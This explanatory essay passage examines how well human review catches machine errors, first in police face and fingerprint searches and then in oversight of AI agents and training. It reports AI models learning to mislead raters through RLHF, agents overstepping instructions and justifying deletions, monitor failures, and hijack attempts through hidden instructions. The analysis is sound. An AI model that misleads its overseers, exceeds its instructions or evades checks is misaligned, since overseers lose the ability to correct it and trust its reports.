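Software can at least hide which candidate it ranked highest. Gibb and Riemen say the Dutch police were considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, but that this needed more research. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* proposes doing the same for faces and also hiding details such as criminal records.

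The proposal rests mainly on the experiment in which fingerprint examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list. Those examiners presumably believed the order meant something. Examiners who know the software has shuffled the list have no reason to favour the first candidate. That prediction is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

The main objection to hiding ranks and scores is that they contain real information. Suppose a list of 20 includes the right person, who ranks first 80 percent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be in any other position. A reviewer who works down the list and stops at the right person will look at three candidates on average, compared with 10.5 on a shuffled list. Stopping early is risky, though, because the reviewer may have stopped at a lookalike. And if the right person is absent, a careful reviewer has to examine all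 20 in either case.

An operator who hides the scores from the reviewer can still use a threshold to keep weak candidates off the list. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest revealing the scores once the reviewer has recorded a decision, and documenting any change the reviewer then makes. A reviewer who overlooked the highest-scoring candidate could then look again, and a supervisor could see whether the decision was based on the faces or the score.

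### Blind verification

In the Dutch system, a possible fingerprint match goes to two further examiners, who each analyse and compare the prints without seeing the other's work. The software blocks each of them from opening the case in the other's queue. Examiners also don't handle cases from their own region, so they are less likely to know about the crime.

If the two examiners disagree, three more make their own comparisons and then discuss them, regardless of seniority. If they still can't agree, the most cautious opinion prevails, which usually means an inconclusive result. A single print can require eight examiners, so the laboratory asks the police whether they need the extra work. Often they don't, because other prints have already identified the same person.

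International guidelines recommend blind verification for faces too. But Yuen (2024) points out in *Face Matching Lineups* that even an examiner who knows nothing about the case may assume that the one suspect on the screen is probably guilty. The Dutch system may have a similar problem. Examiners make these full comparisons only after a colleague has found a possible match, so they can guess what the colleague concluded.

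Blinding also can't stop a close lookalike from fooling both examiners.

### Known-innocent faces and prints

Verifiers would have less reason to expect a match if they saw the suspect among fillers (people known to be innocent), as a witness does in a photo lineup. In an ordinary candidate list, any face might be the offender's, so a wrong choice looks the same as a right one, whereas choosing a filler is a known error.

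In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners compared crime-scene prints with either one suspect's print or several prints. When given several, they made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers. Errors were rare, but the additional prints occasionally exposed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The extra caution that fillers encourage may reduce false identifications but make examiners miss more of the people who did leave the print. The second error was much more common in a study that Gibb and Riemen cite, where fingerprint examiners wrongly excluded the right person at a rate of 7.5 percent and made false identifications at a rate of 0.1 percent.

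A larger study found the same trade-off among students. In Rath, Rocha and colleagues' *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025), 347 undergraduates watched a two-and-a-half-minute training video and then judged eight crime-scene prints each. Some compared each print with a suspect's print alone, and others with a suspect's print and three fillers.

| | Suspect alone | Suspect with three fillers |
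|---|---|---|
| Chose the suspect's print when it matched | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Chose the suspect's print when it did not match | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of choosing the suspect | 1.9 | 2.9 |

A student's choice of the suspect's print became stronger evidence of a match, but students found far fewer of the true matches. A "no match" answer also became weaker evidence of innocence. When the suspect's print did not match, students picked a filler print 60 percent of the time.

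Students who saw fillers were more overconfident than students who saw only the suspect's print, perhaps because their task was harder. This happened even though the software told them whenever they had picked a filler, which should have lowered their confidence. A programming error also gave the two groups slightly different instructions for rating their confidence, but a second experiment, with forensic science students, also found more overconfidence with fillers.

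Yuen compared how accurately people matched a face in a crime video to a suspect's photograph when it was shown alone and when it was shown with photographs of five non-suspects. Adding the non-suspects improved accuracy only if we assume that an innocent suspect was no more likely to be picked than any of them. As with photo lineups, that assumption fails after a face search.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest using similar-looking people who died before the crime, which is a promising way to get better fillers. If the same program finds them by searching with the probe image, they will resemble the offender for the same reason the candidates do. But a database probably holds fewer dead people than living ones, so the best fillers may still resemble the offender less than the best candidates do.

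With good fillers, a police force could also estimate how often reviewers pick innocent candidates, an error it can't observe. Suppose a list has 20 candidates and five fillers, and reviewers pick a filler in 4 of every 100 searches. If each innocent candidate is as likely to be picked as each filler, reviewers will pick an innocent candidate about 16 times in 100 searches where the offender is absent. If the candidates look more like the offender than the fillers do, the true number will be higher.

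Fillers also increase the number of comparisons reviewers must make. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that using them only at the verification stage reduced novices' wrong matches without straining resources.

### Planted test cases

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A face identification unit could similarly plant searches for volunteers whose records it has removed from the database. Every candidate the software returns would then be wrong, so the unit could measure how well it stops false matches by tracking how often reviewers reject the whole list. Planted searches for volunteers still in the database would show how often reviewers miss a true match.

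The planted cases have to be as difficult as the real ones, because a reviewer might reject every candidate for a sharp, well-lit probe image and still accept a lookalike for a blurred one. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the tests, and somebody has to withdraw each test before a detective acts on the result.

A reliable figure requires many tests. If the true catch rate (k) is 70 percent, the standard error from n tests is:

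√(k × (1 − k) / n)

With 50 tests, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 6. If one search in 20 is a test, a unit completes 200 tests in 4,000 searches, for about 5 percent more work. Cigna could have used the same method to test whether its doctors could recognise a wrong denial in 1.2 seconds, by planting claims whose medical records showed that the treatment was necessary.

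### Combining separate judgements

Most of these remedies leave the final decision to a person who eventually sees the machine's result. The alternative is to collect separate ratings from the person and the machine and combine them with a formula. Carragher and Hancock contrast their own experiments, in which people saw the software's answer first, with earlier work on such combinations. Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that averaging people's and algorithms' separate ratings could be more accurate than using either alone.

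Signal detection theory explains how a weaker judge can help a stronger one. If the person's sensitivity is d₁, the machine's is d₂, and their errors are independent, the best combination has a sensitivity of:

d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

One of Carragher and Hancock's programs had a sensitivity of 2.93 and was right on 92.9 percent of pairs. A person with a sensitivity of 1.4 would be right on about 76 percent, much like the study's participants. Combining the program's and the person's judgements would give a sensitivity of 3.25 and be right on about 95 percent. Participants who saw this program's answers and made the final decision themselves were right on only 84 percent.

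That 95 percent is optimistic, because people and machines find many of the same pairs difficult. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

d = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²))

With a correlation of 0.3, the combination would be right on about 93.2 percent of pairs, hardly better than the program alone. An organisation's gain therefore depends on finding reviewers whose mistakes differ from the program's.

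Averaging also gives a more accurate machine more weight, so the reviewer's doubts change the result less often. A police force could keep the human veto by treating any strong disagreement between the two as inconclusive, but it would then lose some true matches.

### One candidate list, from probe to written decision

The following procedure for a burglary investigation combines the Dutch workflow with Stewart and Kukucka's proposals, but the combination is untested. A coordinator handles the names and scores so that the reviewer and the verifier don't have to see them.

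| Step | Person | What this person may see | What this person records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the probe | Coordinator | The video and the case file | Which picture was searched, and why |
| Analyse the probe | Reviewer | The probe image only | Which features are visible, and whether the picture is good enough |
| Prepare the list | Coordinator | 20 candidates with names and scores | The original order, and which five fillers were added |
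| Compare | Reviewer | 25 shuffled faces, one at a time, without names, scores or police records | A rating for each face, from −3 to +3, then locked |
| Reconsider | Reviewer | The scores and original order | Any change, with the reason |
| Verify | Verifier | The probe image, then the chosen face among the five fillers | A separate analysis and six ratings |
| Report | Coordinator | Everything | The result, both sets of ratings and the limits of the picture |

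The coordinator tells the reviewer and the verifier that the burglar may not be on the list. Suppose the reviewer gives one candidate +2 and everyone else a negative rating. The reviewer then learns from the scores that the software had ranked this man ninth, but sees no reason to change the rating.

The verifier doesn't know which face the reviewer chose. She gives the candidate +1, but gives +2 to a man who died two years before the burglary. Her top choice is certainly wrong, which suggests that the picture is too poor to distinguish the candidate from a stranger. The coordinator reports an inconclusive result, and the detective never receives a name. If the verifier had seen only the candidate beside the probe image, her +1 might have been taken as confirmation.

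If both had chosen the candidate, the detective would have received his name with the full report, but only as a lead. The detective would still have needed independent evidence before holding a lineup or seeking a warrant.

The procedure takes 31 comparisons per search, or about an hour at two minutes each. British police run around 25,000 searches a month, so using it for all of them would require more than 150 full-time staff. A force could save much of that time by rejecting poor pictures before the search and reserving the full procedure for cases where a match might lead to an arrest.

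## Human oversight as a safety guarantee for advanced AI

Governments, armies and AI companies rely on people to catch the mistakes of systems that do far more than compare faces. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. United States policies keep people in charge of the use of force, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), even as US forces use AI to choose targets faster. Companies that sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often ask the user to approve the riskier steps.

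As in a police search, the protection that human review provides depends on the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects. A law or a company can require a reviewer, but that requirement does not determine how many errors the reviewer will notice.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also names automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, and requires suppliers to make it possible for overseers to keep this tendency in mind.

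Making overseers aware of the problem is a weak remedy, since a warning did not protect students from being misled by wrong labels in the face-matching experiments. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not require anyone to measure that share. A supplier could provide a warning, a clear display and a stop button without knowing whether the overseer would notice a wrong answer.

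The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from a camera. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Michigan already had two people check the match to Robert Williams. The article does not say whether the second person may know the first one's conclusion, and even a second reviewer who doesn't know it may accept the same lookalike.

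Police may not have to follow this rule. EU or national lawmakers can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include biometric identification. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The rules were due to cover the listed uses from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the start by 16 months.

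An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so its oversight depends mainly on what the developer builds and what the user does with it.

### Approving, rating and signing off

People review advanced AI in at least three ways, the most familiar of which is approving an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An approval prompt lets the user stop such a command before it runs.

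People also rate answers while a company is training a model. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, commonly with this formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The company then trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers. The scores are based on raters' preferences, so if raters consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give such answers.

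The third job is approving work that an agent has already finished, including research. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight to improve its test results and has engineers review the proposed changes in the morning. A reviewer who reads only the finished work may not learn which experiments the agent tried and dropped. If the reviewer accepts a false result, other people and agents may build on it.

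### Green's objection to oversight rules

A rule that requires human oversight may do harm even when everyone follows it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. He concluded from the evidence that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. But officials and the public assume they can, so the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that would otherwise seem too inaccurate or controversial. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

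Suppose a benefits agency is considering a program that gets 500 of every 10,000 decisions wrong. Officials buy it on the assumption that caseworkers will catch 90 percent of the errors, leaving 50. If caseworkers actually catch 20 percent, 400 wrong decisions remain. The officials might have rejected the program had they known.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

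A weak check is better than none if the agency would have used the program anyway. The caseworkers in the example still prevent 100 wrong decisions, as long as they don't overrule too many correct ones. But if the agency bought the program only because caseworkers would check it, the fair comparison is with how the agency made decisions before, and the program may have made things worse. Whether a weak check helps therefore depends partly on how often agencies adopt a system only because oversight was promised, which is hard to find out.

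Human reviewers can also do things that a catch rate doesn't measure, such as hearing an appeal, considering new evidence and taking legal responsibility. An outside reviewer who read Nick van Terheyden's medical record overturned Cigna's denial of his vitamin D test. But that case supports giving people a real appeal more than having a doctor approve each denial in seconds.

Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. An overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their actions (not exhausted, for instance) and intend to do the job properly. Cigna's doctors had the power to reject a denial, but they may have lacked the knowledge, and they had a reason to hurry.

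The Swedish mammography trial is good evidence that Green is too pessimistic about some forms of human oversight. But the trial was also the kind of test Green wants agencies to run instead of assuming that oversight will work.

### What people approve

Anthropic's figures suggest that many users approve an agent's requests out of habit. Anthropic says that developers had to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that users approved 97 percent of the requests. Its earlier figure was 93 percent.

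As with the sepsis alerts that doctors override, the overall rate does not show how well people judge, because most requests are harmless. Measuring their judgment requires planted test cases, which Anthropic used in a test with 1,053 paid professional testers.

Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would have run. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The margin of error is about two percentage points.

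The catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue and habit are likely reasons, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check of its own, so an independent replication would be valuable. But real users could catch three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did and still miss more than half.

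Much of this resembles the police and hospital cases. The reviewer faces many requests and few errors, and the agent has already chosen the command when the prompt appears, so the reviewer sees the machine's answer first. If users had to write down the next command before seeing the agent's, they would soon have little reason to use an agent.

Responsibility is also unclear. The user may assume that the developer has made the agent safe, while the developer can point out that the user approved the command. Some users stop reviewing altogether, which is unsurprising when checks take effort and rarely find anything. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at least once bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

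Users rejected plans far more often than commands, turning down 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan gives users one larger decision about what they want, which they know better than the agent does. Asking for fewer and more meaningful decisions may therefore work better, though the plans may also have needed more changes than the commands did. A good plan also does not prevent a dangerous command later.

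Military AI creates a similar pressure. Kahn and colleagues cite an American army corps in which 20 people using the Maven targeting system matched the performance of an Iraq War unit that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. A commander may still approve every strike, but far fewer people have worked on the information behind it.

### Work the reviewer can't judge

A detective can at least see that two faces look different, but someone who asks an agent to write a program they can't write themselves may be unable to tell a safe command from a dangerous one. In such cases, more time, a smaller workload or a bonus for finding errors would help little. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

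Training on human approval can make this problem worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used human feedback to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct.

Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Training had rewarded answers that people approved, including convincing wrong ones, although the researchers had not tried to make the models deceptive.

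A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's wrong answers include 50 obvious ones and 50 convincing ones, and that raters reject 90 percent of the obvious errors and 30 percent of the convincing ones. If training removes exactly the kinds of answer that raters rejected, the mix changes:

| | Obvious errors | Convincing errors | Raters' catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 60% |
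| After training | 5 | 35 | 37.5% |

The model now makes 40 errors instead of 100, but the raters catch a smaller share of them because training has removed mainly the ones they could see. A strict threshold in a face search similarly leaves fewer false matches, but those that remain are harder to spot. Real training can also teach the model new ways to be convincing.

Wen and colleagues used small models and short time limits, and their result may depend on how they set up the rewards. The result does not show how much today's training methods mislead people. Companies can reward a model for passing tests that don't depend on a rater's impression, though the model may learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

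Anthropic later designed its automatic check to evaluate transcripts with the agent's explanations removed, because an agent might write that a deletion is safe or that the user has implicitly approved it. When Anthropic left in the agent's messages and tool outputs, the check performed worse on real examples of agents overstepping their instructions. This may be partly because a shorter transcript is easier to judge. Still, the result is a good reason to let human reviewers see what an agent did before they read its explanation.

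### What is easier with AI

Overseeing AI agents is easier than overseeing police work in some ways. A company can copy an agent's starting conditions and run the task ten times, while police can't repeat an arrest to see whether it would turn out differently. If the agent reaches different answers, a reviewer knows to look more closely. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because the same model may make the same mistake every time.

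A company can also let an agent work on a copy of a database, then have a reviewer inspect the changes before they are applied to the real one. This gives the reviewer a second chance to find an error before it does harm. It is less useful for actions that nobody can reliably undo, such as sending an email or publishing private data.

Planting errors to test reviewers is also easier in AI oversight than in a face identification unit. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers only had to change the text of a prompt. A company could run such tests all the time, assign the most dangerous requests to the people who catch the most errors, and give the others practice or different work.

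Kahn and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think that the choice of reviewers matters. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people under 26 with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

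On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer after AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

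The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this. Cadets did much better in the practice rounds (77 percent correct versus 52 percent), and they had chosen a military career. Adjusting for practice scores may not capture everything that made them better. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public gained experience with AI in that time. Finally, the cadets volunteered in exchange for a few bonus points, so their answers may not reflect how officers would act in combat.

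One result is less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues suggest. Cadets switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated, but the descriptions were uninformative because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser right or wrong at random. A cadet who trusts a system because someone says it has passed extensive tests will be misled if the tests were poor.

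The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. In both groups, the AI was correct and people did not switch to its answer in about 45 percent of all trials. If half of the advice was correct, that is about nine out of ten of the trials with correct advice. This figure does not show how often people distrusted the AI, because many of them had probably given the right answer already.

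### AI as the reviewer

If people miss most of the dangerous commands, another AI system could check the agent's commands. Claude Code now does this by default for many users, with an automatic check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 937 of the planted commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

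The results also show how much a human reviewer would add to the automatic check:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, hardly more than the automatic check stopped alone. Testers rejected 14.6 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2 percent of the ones it allowed, which only a person could still have stopped. As with faces, the person and the machine seem to find some of the same cases difficult. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so one or two unusual ones could account for some of the gap between the two rejection rates.

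In ordinary use, serious harm was also less common in sessions with the automatic check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 2.4 percent of those with the check included a severe action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic did not assign users at random, so people who chose the check may have been doing different work.

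The automatic check does less well on some real errors. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions during work at Anthropic. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that users themselves review changes to such systems. That advice is sound only if users review carefully, and the tester experiment gives little reason to expect this from someone who has already approved 50 requests.

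AI reviewers can also rely too much on another machine. In an October study, *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in C and C++ programs and gave them notes from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. For each flaw, the researchers had a vulnerable version of the code and a repaired one. They changed the notes while keeping the code the same.

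Some of the notes contained false assurances, such as that a line in the vulnerable version performed a safety check when it did not. Others contained false alarms, such as that the repaired version lacked a check that was there. A model could have found either mistake by reading the code.

One model, deepseek-chat, detected 75 percent of vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64 percent when they gave false assurances. But it correctly cleared more of the repaired functions when the notes raised false alarms (79 percent) than when they were true (67 percent), apparently because the alarm led it to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

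Liu and Gao measured this difference with two shifts. The first is how much a false assurance raises the share of "safe" verdicts compared with true notes, and the second is how much a false alarm raises the share of "vulnerable" verdicts:

asymmetry = shift towards "safe" − shift towards "vulnerable"

For deepseek-chat, the asymmetry is roughly 0.11 − (−0.12), or 0.23. It would be zero if the model followed both kinds of false note equally. The researchers then predicted that the average asymmetry across seven models they had not yet tested would also be positive. It was 0.16, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.24.

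This resembles the experiment in which mammography readers did badly on cancers that the software had left unmarked. Unlike a false alarm, which prompts the reviewer to look, a false assurance gives the reviewer a reason to move on. An agent's report that "all tests passed" is such an assurance, and neither a human nor an AI reviewer should accept it without seeing the tests run.

Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. The most promising wording improved one model's results in a first test but failed in a second. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points on new code. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

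The study was limited in that it used invented false notes and showed the models single functions without the rest of the program. Most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning mode that companies now offer. Some models were not misled by assurances, but they tended to call almost everything vulnerable and so raised many false alarms. The results still show that replacing a human reviewer with an AI one does not remove the need to measure the catch rate.

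### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a much stronger kind of check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line per second would take a person more than two years of full-time work.

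Readers did not have to check it that way, because a proof checker applies the same fixed rules to every line to test whether each step follows from the earlier ones. A persuasive explanation does not affect the result. The Lean community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed by computer both the proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines posted five days after it.

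This left people to judge whether the formal statement at the end of the proof was really the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, the statement is short:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and s is a complex number. A mistake in the statement could make a correct proof worthless. For example, a statement that covered only numbers whose real part is greater than 1 would be true but easy to prove, because the function is never zero there. Many mathematicians can examine a statement this short, and the definitions it uses, before they know anything about the proof.

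The checker doesn't get tired or become less strict after a run of correct proofs, and its result doesn't depend on whether the AI that wrote the proof was honest. The reviewer no longer has to check 17 million lines and is left with a question that experts can answer.

Most work that people want AI to do can't be checked by formal proof. No proof can settle whether the man in the baseball cap was Robert Williams or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. A checker can prove that a program meets a specification, but somebody has to write the specification and may leave out something important. In experimental research, software can confirm the calculations, but not that the instruments worked or that the experiment answered the right question.

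The requests that Anthropic's automatic check got wrong are another example. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", or tidy a proposed code change, may or may not mean to let it overwrite shared work. The user can clarify, but only if the agent asks clearly and the user reads the question.

Even without a full proof, a developer can sometimes reduce how much a human has to check. An agent could list the three files it would delete and use a program to confirm that it will affect nothing else. The user would then only have to decide whether those three files should be deleted.

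### What an oversight claim should state

Knowing that a human reviews every decision is not enough to judge what the review achieves. A useful claim would give the measured catch rate, the kind of errors in the test and the reviewers' workload. In Anthropic's study, for example, paid testers in an unfamiliar project caught 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. It would also help to know how many safe commands they rejected.

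A check's catch rate for one kind of error is a poor guide to its rate for another. The automatic check caught 89 percent of the planted commands in August, while its earlier version caught 83 percent of the 52 real cases. Part of the difference may come from improvements to the check, and part from planted commands being easier to recognise than an agent's plausible mistakes. Neither figure measures how well the check would work against a model that was trying to get past it.

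It takes many tests to establish a high catch rate. If reviewers catch errors at a true rate of k, the chance that they catch every error in n tests is k^n. For a true rate of 99 percent, this chance falls below 5 percent only after about 300 tests. At that 5 percent threshold, a company whose reviewers caught all 20 planted errors can't rule out a true catch rate of 87 percent.

Repeating a test provides less evidence than running a new one. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents through instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the automatic check. If the attempts were independent, this would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4 percent. But there were only 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the upper limit is closer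 to 4 percent.

A claim about oversight also needs a date and the name of the model, because the errors change when a company releases a new version. If the company trained that version on reviewers' approvals, the remaining errors may be the ones those reviewers are least able to see. The company would have to measure again what share of the new model's errors reviewers catch.
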